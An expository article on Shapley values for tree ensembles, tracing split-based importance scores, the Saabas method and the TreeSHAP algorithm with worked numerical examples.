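# Shapley values for tree ensembles: exact local explanations, feature interactions and global model structure

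## Tree ensembles, Shapley values and how a feature is hidden

A tree ensemble is a predictive model whose output is the sum or average of the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for tabular data, where each row is a case (a patient, a loan applicant) and each column is a feature (age, income). Scott Lundberg and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), called tree-based models the most popular non-linear models in practical use. Tree ensembles predict well but are hard to interpret, because nobody can trace a prediction through several hundred trees and add up the results the way they can follow one small tree from top to bottom.

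Shapley values are one way to explain such a model's prediction for a particular case. Lloyd Shapley introduced them to cooperative game theory in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group. When they are used to explain a model, the features are the members and the prediction is the payoff. Suppose a model puts one patient's risk of a stroke at 30 per cent, while its average prediction across all patients is 10 per cent. The Shapley values split the 20-point difference among age, blood pressure and the other features, and a feature that lowers the risk receives a negative amount. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called Shapley values used this way SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

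A SHAP value is a local explanation, which means it explains a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a global method gives age one importance score for all patients, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. Age may dominate a model overall and still matter little for a patient of average age with very high blood pressure.

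### Trees, cover and the running example

A decision tree is a hierarchy of tests. In Laberge and Pequignot's definition (*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, 2022), every internal node holds a feature and a threshold, and a row goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise. The row starts at the topmost node, the root, and moves down until it reaches a leaf, a node with no further test. The number at that leaf is the tree's output. Because a row can take only one route, the output also equals the sum of all the leaves' numbers, each multiplied by 1 if the row meets every condition on the way to that leaf and by 0 otherwise.

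A node's cover is the number of training rows that reach it. The root's cover is the size of the whole training set, and the covers of a node's two children add up to the node's cover. A child's cover divided by its parent's is the share of the parent's training rows that went to that child.

The example for every hand calculation from here on has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. The output is 100 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. The tree splits on A first. Rows with A = 0 land in a leaf with output 0. Rows with A = 1 meet a second split, on B, which leads to a leaf with output 0 and a leaf with output 100. The training data are 100 rows:

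| A | B | Number of rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The root has a cover of 100 and sends 50 rows each way. Of the 50 rows that reach the node that splits on B, 40 go on to the leaf with output 100. The average output is 40. The row to explain is (1,1), with an output of 100, so the task is to divide the difference of 60 between A and B.

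According to the review *Decision trees*, a tree's decision comes with a rule. In this small tree, the rule is that the output is 100 because A = 1 and B = 1. This partly explains the output, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed, such as whether A should be credited with 30 or 50 of the 60 points.

Ensembles lose even the readable rule. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the rows, usually with a random choice of features on offer at each split, and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence: each new tree fits the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and the algorithm adds a scaled-down copy of it to the running total. In *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind a widely used boosting program, the finished model is a plain sum of functions, one per tree, with a numerical score on every leaf. For $T$ trees,

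$$f(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Dividing each tree's output by $T$ gives a random forest the same form. The rule for a prediction would now join all the tests that the row meets across the trees. With 500 trees of depth 6, that is up to 3,000 tests.

### The Shapley value

A game, in the technical sense, is a function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which employees come to work that day. The rise in profit when employee $i$ joins a group $S$ is the employee's marginal contribution to that group. It varies with the group: the only driver in a delivery firm contributes a great deal if someone has packed the goods and nothing if nobody has. The Shapley value is a weighted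 average of a player's marginal contributions to all the groups that lack that player. With $M$ players, whose full set is $N$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive one at a time in a random order. The members of $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and everyone else can come after $i$ in $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $M!$ orders in all. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where $i$ arrives second, and 1/3 when $i$ arrives last.

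For a model, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when we know only the values of the features in $S$. A feature "arrives" when we learn its value.

Many other rules could divide the total. The argument for this one is that Shapley proved it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which are conditions a fair division ought to meet. Laberge and Pequignot explain the axioms using salaries. The salaries must add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the company's gain from having everyone at work. An employee whose presence never changes the profit is a dummy and earns nothing. Symmetry means that two employees who make the same difference to every group earn the same salary. Linearity means that someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately, and that if a company's profits shrink by some factor, its salaries shrink by the same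 factor.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, set out the proof of uniqueness using one game for each group of players, which pays 1 if the whole group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Every game that pays nothing to the empty coalition is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines each player's share in it.

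Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from different requirements, chosen with explanations in mind. They considered every method that gives each feature a number and adds those numbers to a constant, and showed that, for a given game, only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once.

Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Shapley values satisfy it because, whatever order the features are added in, the successive changes sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Consistency means that if a model is changed so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. Shapley values satisfy this because each one is an average of the feature's contributions with positive weights, and such an average cannot fall when none of its terms does. It is harder to prove that no other locally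 accurate method is consistent, and for this Lundberg and Lee drew on a theorem that H. P. Young published in 1985. The remaining property, missingness, requires that a feature absent from the original input receive zero. It has no effect on a table row with every column filled in, but Lundberg and Lee needed it to carry the game-theoretic proof over to their class of explanations.

Linearity is the most useful axiom for ensembles because it lets one explain each tree separately and add up the results. If $v_t$ is the game for tree $t$, then $v_1+\dots+v_T$ is the game for the whole model, and the ensemble's SHAP values are the sums of its trees' SHAP values, as *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) notes. This additivity applies to the trees' raw output, which in an XGBoost classifier is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a class with probability $p$. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the SHAP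 values of such a classifier add up to log-odds by default, so a user has to transform the sum before comparing it with a predicted probability.

The formula is slow to calculate directly because it needs $v(S)$ for each of the $2^M$ coalitions of $M$ features. A single row requires 1,024 of these values with ten features and more than a billion with thirty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, and Chen and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every game. The TreeSHAP algorithms of 2018–2020 use the structure of trees to compute their exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

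### Choosing a game

Shapley values are defined for a game, but a trained model is a function of a complete row and cannot simply be run without B. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 explanation methods that hide features from a model and found a wide range of conventions for doing so. Under most of them, $v(S)$ depends only on the known features and equals the model's actual output when nothing is hidden. These two conditions still leave many ways to define $v(S)$ when some features are hidden.

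Some simple ways of hiding a feature have clear faults. Training a separate model for every subset of the $M$ features takes $2^M$ models, and only one of them is the model being explained. Setting hidden features to zero is a problem because zero is often an arbitrary code. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model in which one feature is gender, explaining the same man's prediction under two codings against a baseline of zeros. Gender receives an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when they are coded as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions.

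The usual remedy is to average the output over many possible values of the hidden features. For trees, three ways of averaging matter. In the formulas below, $x$ is the row to explain, $x_S$ its known values, and $\bar S$ the set of hidden features.

The path-dependent game needs nothing beyond the tree and its covers. Start at the root. At a split on a known feature, follow the row's own branch. At a split on a hidden feature, follow both branches and weight each by its share of the cover. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on fast computation, gives the result as a sum over leaves, which for one tree amounts to

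$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell} w_\ell \prod_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{path}(\ell)} q_e(S).$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the output at leaf $\ell$, and the product has one factor $q_e$ for each branch $e$ on the path to that leaf. If the branch belongs to a split on a known feature, $q_e$ is 1 when the row takes that branch and 0 otherwise. If the feature is hidden, $q_e$ is the share of the parent's cover that went down that branch. One evaluation of $v(S)$ passes through the tree once, so its running time grows with the number of leaves, $L$. Over all coalitions and all trees, brute force would take on the order of $TL\,2^M$ steps.

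The interventional game needs a set of $R$ background rows $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(R)}$, typically a sample of the training data. It combines the known features of $x$ with the hidden features of each background row in turn, and averages the model's outputs on these mixtures:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The known values don't influence the replacements, so a mixture may be a combination that never occurs, such as a grown man's height with a small child's weight. Chen and colleagues call this the marginal approach, and both names are common.

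The conditional game averages the hidden features over their true distribution among cases with the same known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Conditioning gives realistic replacements, but in practice nobody knows the conditional distribution. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Very few rows in a dataset will match that height exactly, perhaps only the row being explained, so estimating the average requires an approximation or a second model.

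The name "SHAP value" covers all three cases, partly for historical reasons. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values through the conditional game and then, because it was hard to compute, approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. The conditional and interventional games coincide under that assumption but generally differ when features are correlated. Covert and colleagues describe the path-dependent game as another rough approximation to the conditional one. By default, the current SHAP library uses the interventional game if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent game otherwise. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which game answers the question users have in mind.

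The games agree when both features are hidden and when neither is. If the 100 rows of the running example serve as both the background data and the true distribution, then $v(\emptyset)=40$ and $v(\{A,B\})=100$ in every game, so they all divide the same 60 points. The choice of game affects only the values of A alone and B alone, and therefore how the 60 points are split between them.

### The running example in the path-dependent game

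With two features there are four coalitions to evaluate for the row (1,1):

| Known features | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50/100 of the weight goes to A = 1, and 40/50 of that to B = 1: 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 | 40 |
| A | The row follows A = 1; 40/50 of the weight goes to B = 1: 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
| B | 50/100 of the weight goes to A = 1; the row follows B = 1: 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| A and B | The row follows both branches to its own leaf | 100 |

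There are two orders of arrival. If A comes first, the expected output rises from 40 to 80, and B then takes it from 80 to 100, so A contributes 40 and B 20. If B comes first, it contributes only 10, from 40 to 50, and A contributes the remaining 50. Each order has weight one half:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(40+50)=45,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(20+10)=15.$$

The two add up to 60, as local accuracy requires.

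The uniqueness proof gives another way to calculate the same numbers. The game's value is a constant 40, plus 40 when A is known, plus 10 when B is known, plus another 10 when both are known. A is credited with the 40 that depends on it alone, B is credited with the 10 that depends on it alone, and the last 10 is split equally between them.

We can check linearity by adding a second tree with a single split, on B, that outputs 10 if B = 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training rows have B = 1, so this tree's average output is 5. For the row (1,1), its SHAP values are 0 for A and 5 for B. The ensemble of the two trees then has SHAP values of 45 for A and 20 for B. These sum to 65, which is the difference between the ensemble's prediction of 110 and its average of 45. A third feature that neither tree tests would be a dummy in this game and receive 0. Laberge and Pequignot prove that such features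 can also be left out of the calculation, because they don't change the other features' values, however many there are.

A receives three times as much as B because the tree splits on A first. The output depends on the two features in the same way, and the data are symmetric, with 10 rows of (1,0) and 10 of (0,1). When B is hidden, the weights at its split come from the 50 rows with A = 1, and four-fifths of those rows also have B = 1. When A is hidden, the weights at the root come from all 100 rows, even though B is known to be 1. A tree that split on B first and A second would compute the same function, but its path-dependent values would be 15 for A and 45 for B.

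This does not break the symmetry axiom, which applies to players who are interchangeable in $v$. A and B are not interchangeable here, because A alone gives 80 and B alone gives 50. Chen and colleagues warn that although Shapley values always satisfy the axioms for the chosen game, a property of the game need not be a property of the model.

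## Before 2018: crediting features by the splits that use them

For decades before anyone computed Shapley values for trees, people judged a feature mainly by the splits that use it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, listed three global scores in common use: split counts, Gain and permutation importance. In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas adapted the idea behind Gain to single predictions. The Saabas method turned out to be a Shapley calculation that uses only one order of the features.

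### Three global scores

The simplest score is the number of splits that use a feature, across all the trees. A training algorithm picks the most informative split it can find at each node, so a feature that it picks often presumably matters. But a split at the root, which sorts every training row, counts the same as a split near the leaves that sorts a dozen rows. The running example has one split on A and one on B, so both features score 1.

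Gain, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984, measures how much each split improves the predictions. It also goes by the names Gini importance and mean decrease in impurity. The impurity $I(n)$ of a node $n$ describes how mixed the outcomes of its training rows are. For a numerical outcome this can be the variance. For classes it is often the Gini index, the probability that two rows drawn at random from the node belong to different classes. Let $c_n$ be the node's cover, $c_0$ the root's cover, and $a$ and $b$ the node's two children. In the definition that Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, use, feature $i$ earns from one tree

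$$\mathrm{Gain}_i=\sum_{n\ \text{splits on}\ i}\frac{c_n}{c_0}\left[I(n)-\frac{c_a}{c_n}I(a)-\frac{c_b}{c_n}I(b)\right].$$

In the running example, 40 of the 100 rows have an output of 100 and the rest have 0, which gives a variance of 2,400 at the root. After the split on A, the 50 rows with A = 0 all have the same output, so their variance is zero. The 50 rows with A = 1 have an average of 80 and a variance of 1,600. Since they are half of the data, the remaining variance is 800, and A is credited with the reduction of 1,600. The split on B removes the last 800.

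A's score is therefore twice B's, although the function treats them alike and the data are symmetric. A split on B at the root would have reduced the variance by the same 1,600, so the training algorithm had to break a tie, and the feature it chose got the larger score. The root split is also credited for information that the two features share. Four-fifths of the rows with A = 1 also have B = 1, so knowing A reveals much of what B would.

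Programs differ in how they combine Gain across splits. XGBoost offers both a total and an average per split, according to the documentation of Alibi, a library of explanation methods. The two can rank features differently, because a feature used in many splits with little Gain may have a high total but a low average.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when we shuffle a feature's column in a test set, which breaks the feature's link with the outcome. If we shuffle A in the running example, the output can change only for rows with B = 1, which are half of the data. Each of these rows has an even chance of receiving the wrong value of A, so on average a quarter of all rows end up with an error of 100, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2,500. Shuffling B gives the same result. The order of the splits has no effect, because the method uses only the model's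 outputs.

The two scores add up to 5,000, more than twice the total variance of 2,400, so they do not divide the variance between the features. Shuffling also creates combinations of feature values that are rare in the data, though some variants reduce this problem by shuffling only within groups of similar rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* notes that permutation can also miss effects that depend on several features at once.

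None of these scores explains an individual prediction. When *Explainable AI for Trees* used global scores as local explanations, the scores did significantly worse than true local explanations on many of the paper's benchmark metrics.

### Following one row down the tree

The Saabas method starts from the average output of the training rows at each node. The row to explain moves from the root to its leaf, and at every step the average changes. The method credits each change to the feature that the node splits on. If $\bar f(n)$ is the average at node $n$ and $n^{+}$ is the child that the row enters next,

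$$\phi_i^{\text{Saabas}}=\sum_{\substack{n\ \text{on the row's path}\\ n\ \text{splits on}\ i}}\bigl[\bar f(n^{+})-\bar f(n)\bigr].$$

For the row (1,1), the average goes from 40 at the root to 80 at the node that splits on B, and then to 100 at the leaf, so A receives +40 and B receives +20. The changes along a path always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the method satisfies local accuracy. An ensemble's values are the sum or average of its trees' values, depending on how it combines their outputs.

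Unlike Gain, these contributions have a sign, as *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) points out. For the row (1,0), the average rises from 40 to 80 and then drops to 0, so A receives +40 and B −80. In *Why model interpretation?*, a copy of the original post, Saabas compares the result with linear regression, where each feature has one fixed coefficient. In a tree, a value's contribution depends on the rest of the row. B = 1 contributes +20 when A = 1 and nothing when A = 0, because rows with A = 0 never reach the split on B.

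Once the node averages are in memory, explaining a prediction with this method also takes little more computation than making it. Lundberg and Lee reported in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) that the then-latest version of XGBoost had the method built in. ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, uses the same approach to explain XGBoost predictions.

### One order out of many

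The Saabas values for (1,1) are the contributions from the path-dependent calculation when A arrives first. The SHAP values of 45 and 15 average these with the contributions when B arrives first. The Saabas method uses only the order of the splits on the row's path. Its values match the contributions from that order exactly as long as no path tests the same feature twice. If a later node tests a feature again, the earlier node's average reflects only a range of that feature's values, whereas in the game its value is fully known.

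Using only one order creates a bias that depends on a feature's position in the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* demonstrates this with multi-way AND functions, whose output is high only if every feature is 1. For example, a function of three independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, could output 100 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the row (1,1,1), the node averages are then 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. The Saabas method credits the first split with 12.5, the second with 25 and the third with 50, while each feature's SHAP value is about 29.2. With ten such features, the Saabas method would credit the last split with 50 and the first with about 0.1.

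Lundberg's team found this especially troubling because a greedy training algorithm, which takes the best available split at each node, tends to put the most important features near the root. The bias can also run the other way. In the running example, the first split gets more credit than the second because A and B are correlated and A = 1 makes B = 1 likely. In both cases, a feature's position in the tree affects its credit, even when all features play the same role in the function.

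An extreme case is exclusive or (XOR), where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. Saabas used it in a later post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016), as an example of an interaction that separate contributions cannot capture. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5 at the root and stays there after the first split. The second split moves it to 0 or 1, so the feature used second receives all the credit, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit equally because neither feature is informative without the other.

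### A feature that matters more and scores less

The stronger objection from Lundberg and colleagues is that the Saabas method, Gain and split counts all violate consistency. Their example uses two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to Model A's output whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 0 with no symptoms or fever alone, 10 with cough alone and 90 with both. Each of the four symptom combinations has the same number of training rows.

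Model A splits on Fever first and then on Cough in both branches. In Model B, Cough has become the more informative feature, so it moves to the root, and Fever fills the two splits below. The local scores in this table are for a patient with both symptoms:

| Score | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
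| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain (total) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

In Model A, the average output is 20. It rises to 40 among patients with fever and to 80 among those who also have a cough, so the Saabas method gives Fever 20 and Cough 40. In Model B, the average output is 25. It rises to 50 among patients with a cough and to 90 among those who also have fever, so Cough gets 25 and Fever 40.

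Cough contributes more in Model B than in Model A in every coalition. Learning about Cough first raises the expected output by 25 instead of 20, and learning about it after Fever raises the expected output by 45 instead of 40. But Cough's Saabas value falls from 40 to 25. Fever's contributions are the same in both models, 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, but its Saabas value doubles. The SHAP values change as consistency requires, with Cough rising by 5 and Fever staying at 30.

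Gain and split counts fail in the same way, and in Model B both rank Fever above Cough, while permutation importance ranks them correctly. Gain per split avoids this failure only because one of Cough's two splits in Model A achieves almost nothing, which halves Cough's average to 400, below its 625 in Model B. If we prune that split, the average falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B, just as the total does.

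Lundberg and colleagues argued that an inconsistent score makes it hard to compare features at all, because the feature with the higher score may be the less important one. They built their small example to expose this problem, so it proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they happen in large ensembles.

### When the Saabas method gives SHAP values

With enough suitably random trees, the single orders average out. *Explainable AI for Trees* proves that, for features with two possible values, Saabas values converge to SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of totally random, fully developed trees. Trees are totally random if chance alone picks the feature at each split, and fully developed if they keep splitting until they have used all the features.

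The proof matches each path through a tree to an order of the features. In a fully developed tree on binary features, a row's path tests every feature once, in a random order, so the tree's Saabas values for that row are the marginal contributions for that order. In an infinite ensemble every order appears equally often, so averaging over the trees is equivalent to averaging over the orders in the Shapley formula. The game is conditional because each node average covers exactly the training rows that share the known values.

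In the running example, half of the random trees would split on A first and half on B first. For the row (1,1), trees that split on A first credit A with 40 and B with 20, and trees that split on B first credit A with 20 and B with 40, so each feature averages 30. In the conditional game, knowing either feature alone gives an expected output of 80, and each feature's SHAP value is also 30.

Gain has a similar limit. Earlier work had linked Gain to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Sutera and colleagues proved that, under comparable conditions, Gain equals the Shapley value of a game in which $v(S)$ is the mutual information between the features in $S$ and the outcome. They also defined a local version of Gain with the same property.

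Real ensembles do not meet these conditions. They have a finite number of trees, and just ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Adding trees would cover more of these orders if they were random, but ordinary training chooses splits by how much they reduce the loss, so a strong feature keeps appearing near the root and some orders may never occur. Sutera and colleagues call a related effect masking. A feature that is slightly less informative than the other candidates for a split may rarely or never be chosen. Most boosted trees are also shallow, and a path in a tree of depth 6 tests at most six features. Numerical features can appear several times on one path, which the theorem does not cover.

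The practical difference can still be small, at least in random forests. Sutera and colleagues trained 1,000 randomized trees to recognise handwritten digits from 64 pixels and compared the sizes of the local Saabas and TreeSHAP scores. The average correlation was close to 1 whether the algorithm chose each split from one random pixel or from all 64, although agreement on individual images varied more. Loecher (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, also found extremely high correlations in random forests and very similar rankings of the features.

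In 2017, Lundberg and Lee found a visible difference between Saabas values and SHAP values for boosted trees. They trained an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth up to six to predict the cognitive scores of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from 200 features derived from gene expression. They then grouped participants whose predictions had similar explanations and measured how much of the variation in cognitive scores the groups accounted for. Groups based on SHAP values accounted for significantly more than groups based on Saabas values, which accounted for significantly more than groups based on the raw features. The raw-feature groups were no better than random.

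## 2018–2020: exact Shapley values in polynomial time

SHAP values avoid the position bias of the Saabas method by averaging over every order of the $M$ features, but the Shapley formula requires $v(S)$ for $2^M$ coalitions. TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues at the University of Washington developed between 2017 and 2020, computes the same averages in a number of steps that depends on the size of the trees, not the number of features. Its first version computes Shapley values for the path-dependent game.

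The algorithm grew out of KernelSHAP, a slower and more general method proposed in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP values. KernelSHAP runs any model on many sampled coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by linear regression. According to Lundberg's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, the group used this general approach in a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall during surgery, and then turned to trees.

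The tree algorithm first appeared in June 2017, in Lundberg and Lee's short paper comparing SHAP values with the Saabas method on the Alzheimer's data. It already had the two central routines, EXTEND and UNWIND. Gabriel Erion, whom they thanked for suggestions that simplified the algorithm, became a co-author of the 2018 preprint. By then XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, included implementations. In 2019, *Explainable AI for Trees* added an analysis of the running time and a comparison with sampling methods, and named the software TreeExplainer. The journal version came out in 2020.

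### The slow way

The direct method computes each $v(S)$ with the recursive procedure that defines the path-dependent game, following both branches wherever a split's feature is hidden. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) point out in *GPUTreeShap* that C4.5, a tree-learning program from 1993, handles missing values the same way.

One pass through a tree takes $O(L)$ steps, meaning the number grows at most in proportion to $L$. Computing one feature's Shapley value takes $2^M$ passes per tree, so the total for all $M$ features and $T$ trees is $O(TLM2^M)$. Storing each $v(S)$ for reuse would remove most of the factor $M$, but the exponential factor $2^M$ would remain.

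### One leaf at a time

The first way to reduce the computation is to split the game by leaf. In the path-dependent game, $v(S)$ is a sum over leaves, so by linearity we can compute the Shapley values for each leaf separately and add them up. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's game. All the others are dummies, so we can leave them out.

Suppose the path to leaf $\ell$ tests a set $P$ of $d$ different features. For each feature $j$ in $P$, the known factor $k_j$ is 1 if the row meets the path's conditions on $j$ and 0 otherwise. The hidden factor $h_j$ is the fraction of the cover at the split on $j$ that follows the path. The leaf's contribution to $v(S)$ is its output $w_\ell$ multiplied by $k_j$ for each path feature in $S$ and by $h_j$ for each path feature not in $S$.

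When feature $i$ joins a coalition, only its own factor changes, from $h_i$ to $k_i$. The leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of $i$ is therefore

$$\phi_i^{\ell}=w_\ell\,(k_i-h_i)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\prod_{j\in S}k_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup\{i\})}h_j .$$

*Fast TreeSHAP* proves an equivalent formula and identifies it as the basis of the algorithm. The sum is the average, over all orders in which the features can arrive, of the product of the other features' factors at the moment $i$ arrives.

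This step alone reduces the number of coalitions from $2^M$ for the whole model to at most $2^D$ for each leaf. With 79 features and trees of depth 4, each leaf has at most 16 coalitions, so this step provides most of the saving. In deeper trees $2^D$ is still a problem because it doubles with every level, reaching 1,024 at depth 10 and 65,536 at depth 16.

### Grouping coalitions by size

To avoid listing the coalitions one by one, the algorithm has to combine them as it moves down the tree. Lundberg and colleagues explain that the Shapley formula weights a coalition according to its size, so the algorithm cannot simply sum the weights with which all the coalitions reach a branch, because a single total mixes coalitions of different sizes.

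For example, suppose a path has three features, the row meets all their conditions, and we want the credit due to one of them. The other two can form four coalitions. If their hidden factors are both 0.5, the four coalitions reach the leaf with weights 0.25 (neither known), 0.5, 0.5 (one known) and 1 (both known), which add up to 2.25. If the hidden factors are 0.8 and 0.25 instead, the weights are 0.2, 0.25, 0.8 and 1, which also add up to 2.25. The Shapley formula multiplies the weights by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 before adding them, which gives about 0.583 in the first case and 0.575 in the second, so the Shapley sum cannot be computed from the total alone.

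Coalitions of the same size always have the same Shapley weight, so the algorithm can add them together. A path with $d$ features has $d+1$ possible coalition sizes, from 0 to $d$, so the algorithm can replace $2^d$ separate coalitions with a list of $d+1$ numbers.

### EXTEND

EXTEND updates this list when the path reaches a new feature. Let $u_s$ be the combined weight of all coalitions of size $s$, including their Shapley weight. At the root there is only the empty coalition, so the list is just $u_0=1$.

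A new feature turns each existing coalition into two. One leaves the feature hidden, so it keeps its size, and its weight is multiplied by $h$. The other includes the feature, so its size grows by one, and its weight is multiplied by $k$. If the new feature is the $d$-th on the path, the new list is

$$u_s^{\text{new}}=h\,\frac{d-s}{d+1}\,u_s+k\,\frac{s}{d+1}\,u_{s-1},\qquad s=0,\dots,d,$$

where any $u$ outside the old list counts as 0. The two fractions adjust the Shapley weights to the longer path. After $d$ features, a coalition of size $s$ has the weight $s!\,(d-s)!/(d+1)!$. This is the Shapley weight in a game with $d+1$ players, made up of the $d$ features on the path and one further player whose contribution we want to measure.

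At every split, the algorithm follows both branches, giving each its own copy of the list. The split feature has $k=1$ on the branch the row takes. On the other branch it has $k=0$, which removes every coalition that contains the feature. The algorithm still has to visit that branch because coalitions without the feature send part of their weight there.

### UNWIND and the credit at a leaf

At a leaf, the feature whose contribution we want is already one of the $d$ features in the list, but the formula for $\phi_i^\ell$ requires a sum over the other features only. UNWIND takes the feature out again by solving the EXTEND equation backwards. If $k=1$, it starts with the largest size and works down:

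$$u_{s-1}=\frac{d+1}{s}\left[u_s^{\text{new}}-h\,\frac{d-s}{d+1}\,u_s\right],\qquad s=d,\dots,1.$$

When $s=d$, the second term is zero, so the first result needs only the last number in the list. Each later result uses the one before it. If $k=0$, the EXTEND equation has only its first term, so dividing gives each $u_s$.

The remaining $d-1$ features then have the weights $s!\,(d-1-s)!/d!$, which are exactly those in the formula for $\phi_i^\ell$. The credit is

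$$\phi_i^{\ell}=w_\ell\,(k_i-h_i)\sum_s u_s ,$$

with the sum taken over the list without $i$. The algorithm does this for every feature on the path, each time starting from the full list.

EXTEND and UNWIND are commutative, so features can enter or leave the list in any order with the same result. UNWIND can therefore remove a feature from near the root as easily as the last one added. Without UNWIND, the algorithm would have to rebuild the list for every feature at every leaf, with up to $D-1$ calls to EXTEND each time. The SHAP library's code saves a little more work by summing the numbers as it computes them instead of storing the shortened list.

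### The running example

We only need the leaf with output 100 to explain the row (1,1), because the other two leaves output 0 and contribute nothing. The path to it tests A and then B, and the row meets both conditions, so both known factors are 1. The hidden factor is 50/100 = 0.5 for A and 40/50 = 0.8 for B.

| Step | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the root | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with A | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
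| EXTEND with B | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.333 |
| UNWIND A from the full list | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| UNWIND B from the full list | 0.25 | 0.5 | |

The third row agrees with a direct count. If neither feature is known, the leaf receives a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and multiplying by the Shapley weight of 1/3 gives 0.133. If one feature is known, the leaf receives 0.8 (A known) or 0.5 (B known). The Shapley weight is 1/6 in both cases, so together they contribute 1.3/6 = 0.217. If both are known, the leaf receives a weight of 1, which contributes 1/3 = 0.333.

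For A, UNWIND leaves 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9. For B, it leaves 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75. The credits are

$$\phi_A=100\times(1-0.5)\times0.9=45,\qquad \phi_B=100\times(1-0.8)\times0.75=15,$$

the same values as in the calculation with four coalitions. The 0.9 is the average of B's two possible factors when A arrives: 1 if B is already known and 0.8 if it is still hidden.

The same leaf also produces the explanation of the row (1,0), although that row never reaches it. B's known factor is now 0 because the row fails the condition B = 1. After UNWIND removes A, the list is 0.4 and 0, so A receives 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. Removing B leaves 0.25 and 0.5 as before, so B receives 100 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.75 = −60. The two add up to −40, which is the output of 0 minus the average of 40. A leaf with a positive output that the row doesn't reach therefore contributes negatively to the Shapley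 values of the features whose conditions the row fails.

Repeating the calculation with the pseudocode in the 2019 and 2020 papers gives 37.5 for A and 6 for B, which do not add up to 60, because the printed EXTEND uses the length of the list before the new entry is added instead of the length afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues print the correct fractions, and the SHAP library's code uses them. The mistake seems to be confined to the printed pseudocode, since Lundberg's team compared the software with the brute-force method on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

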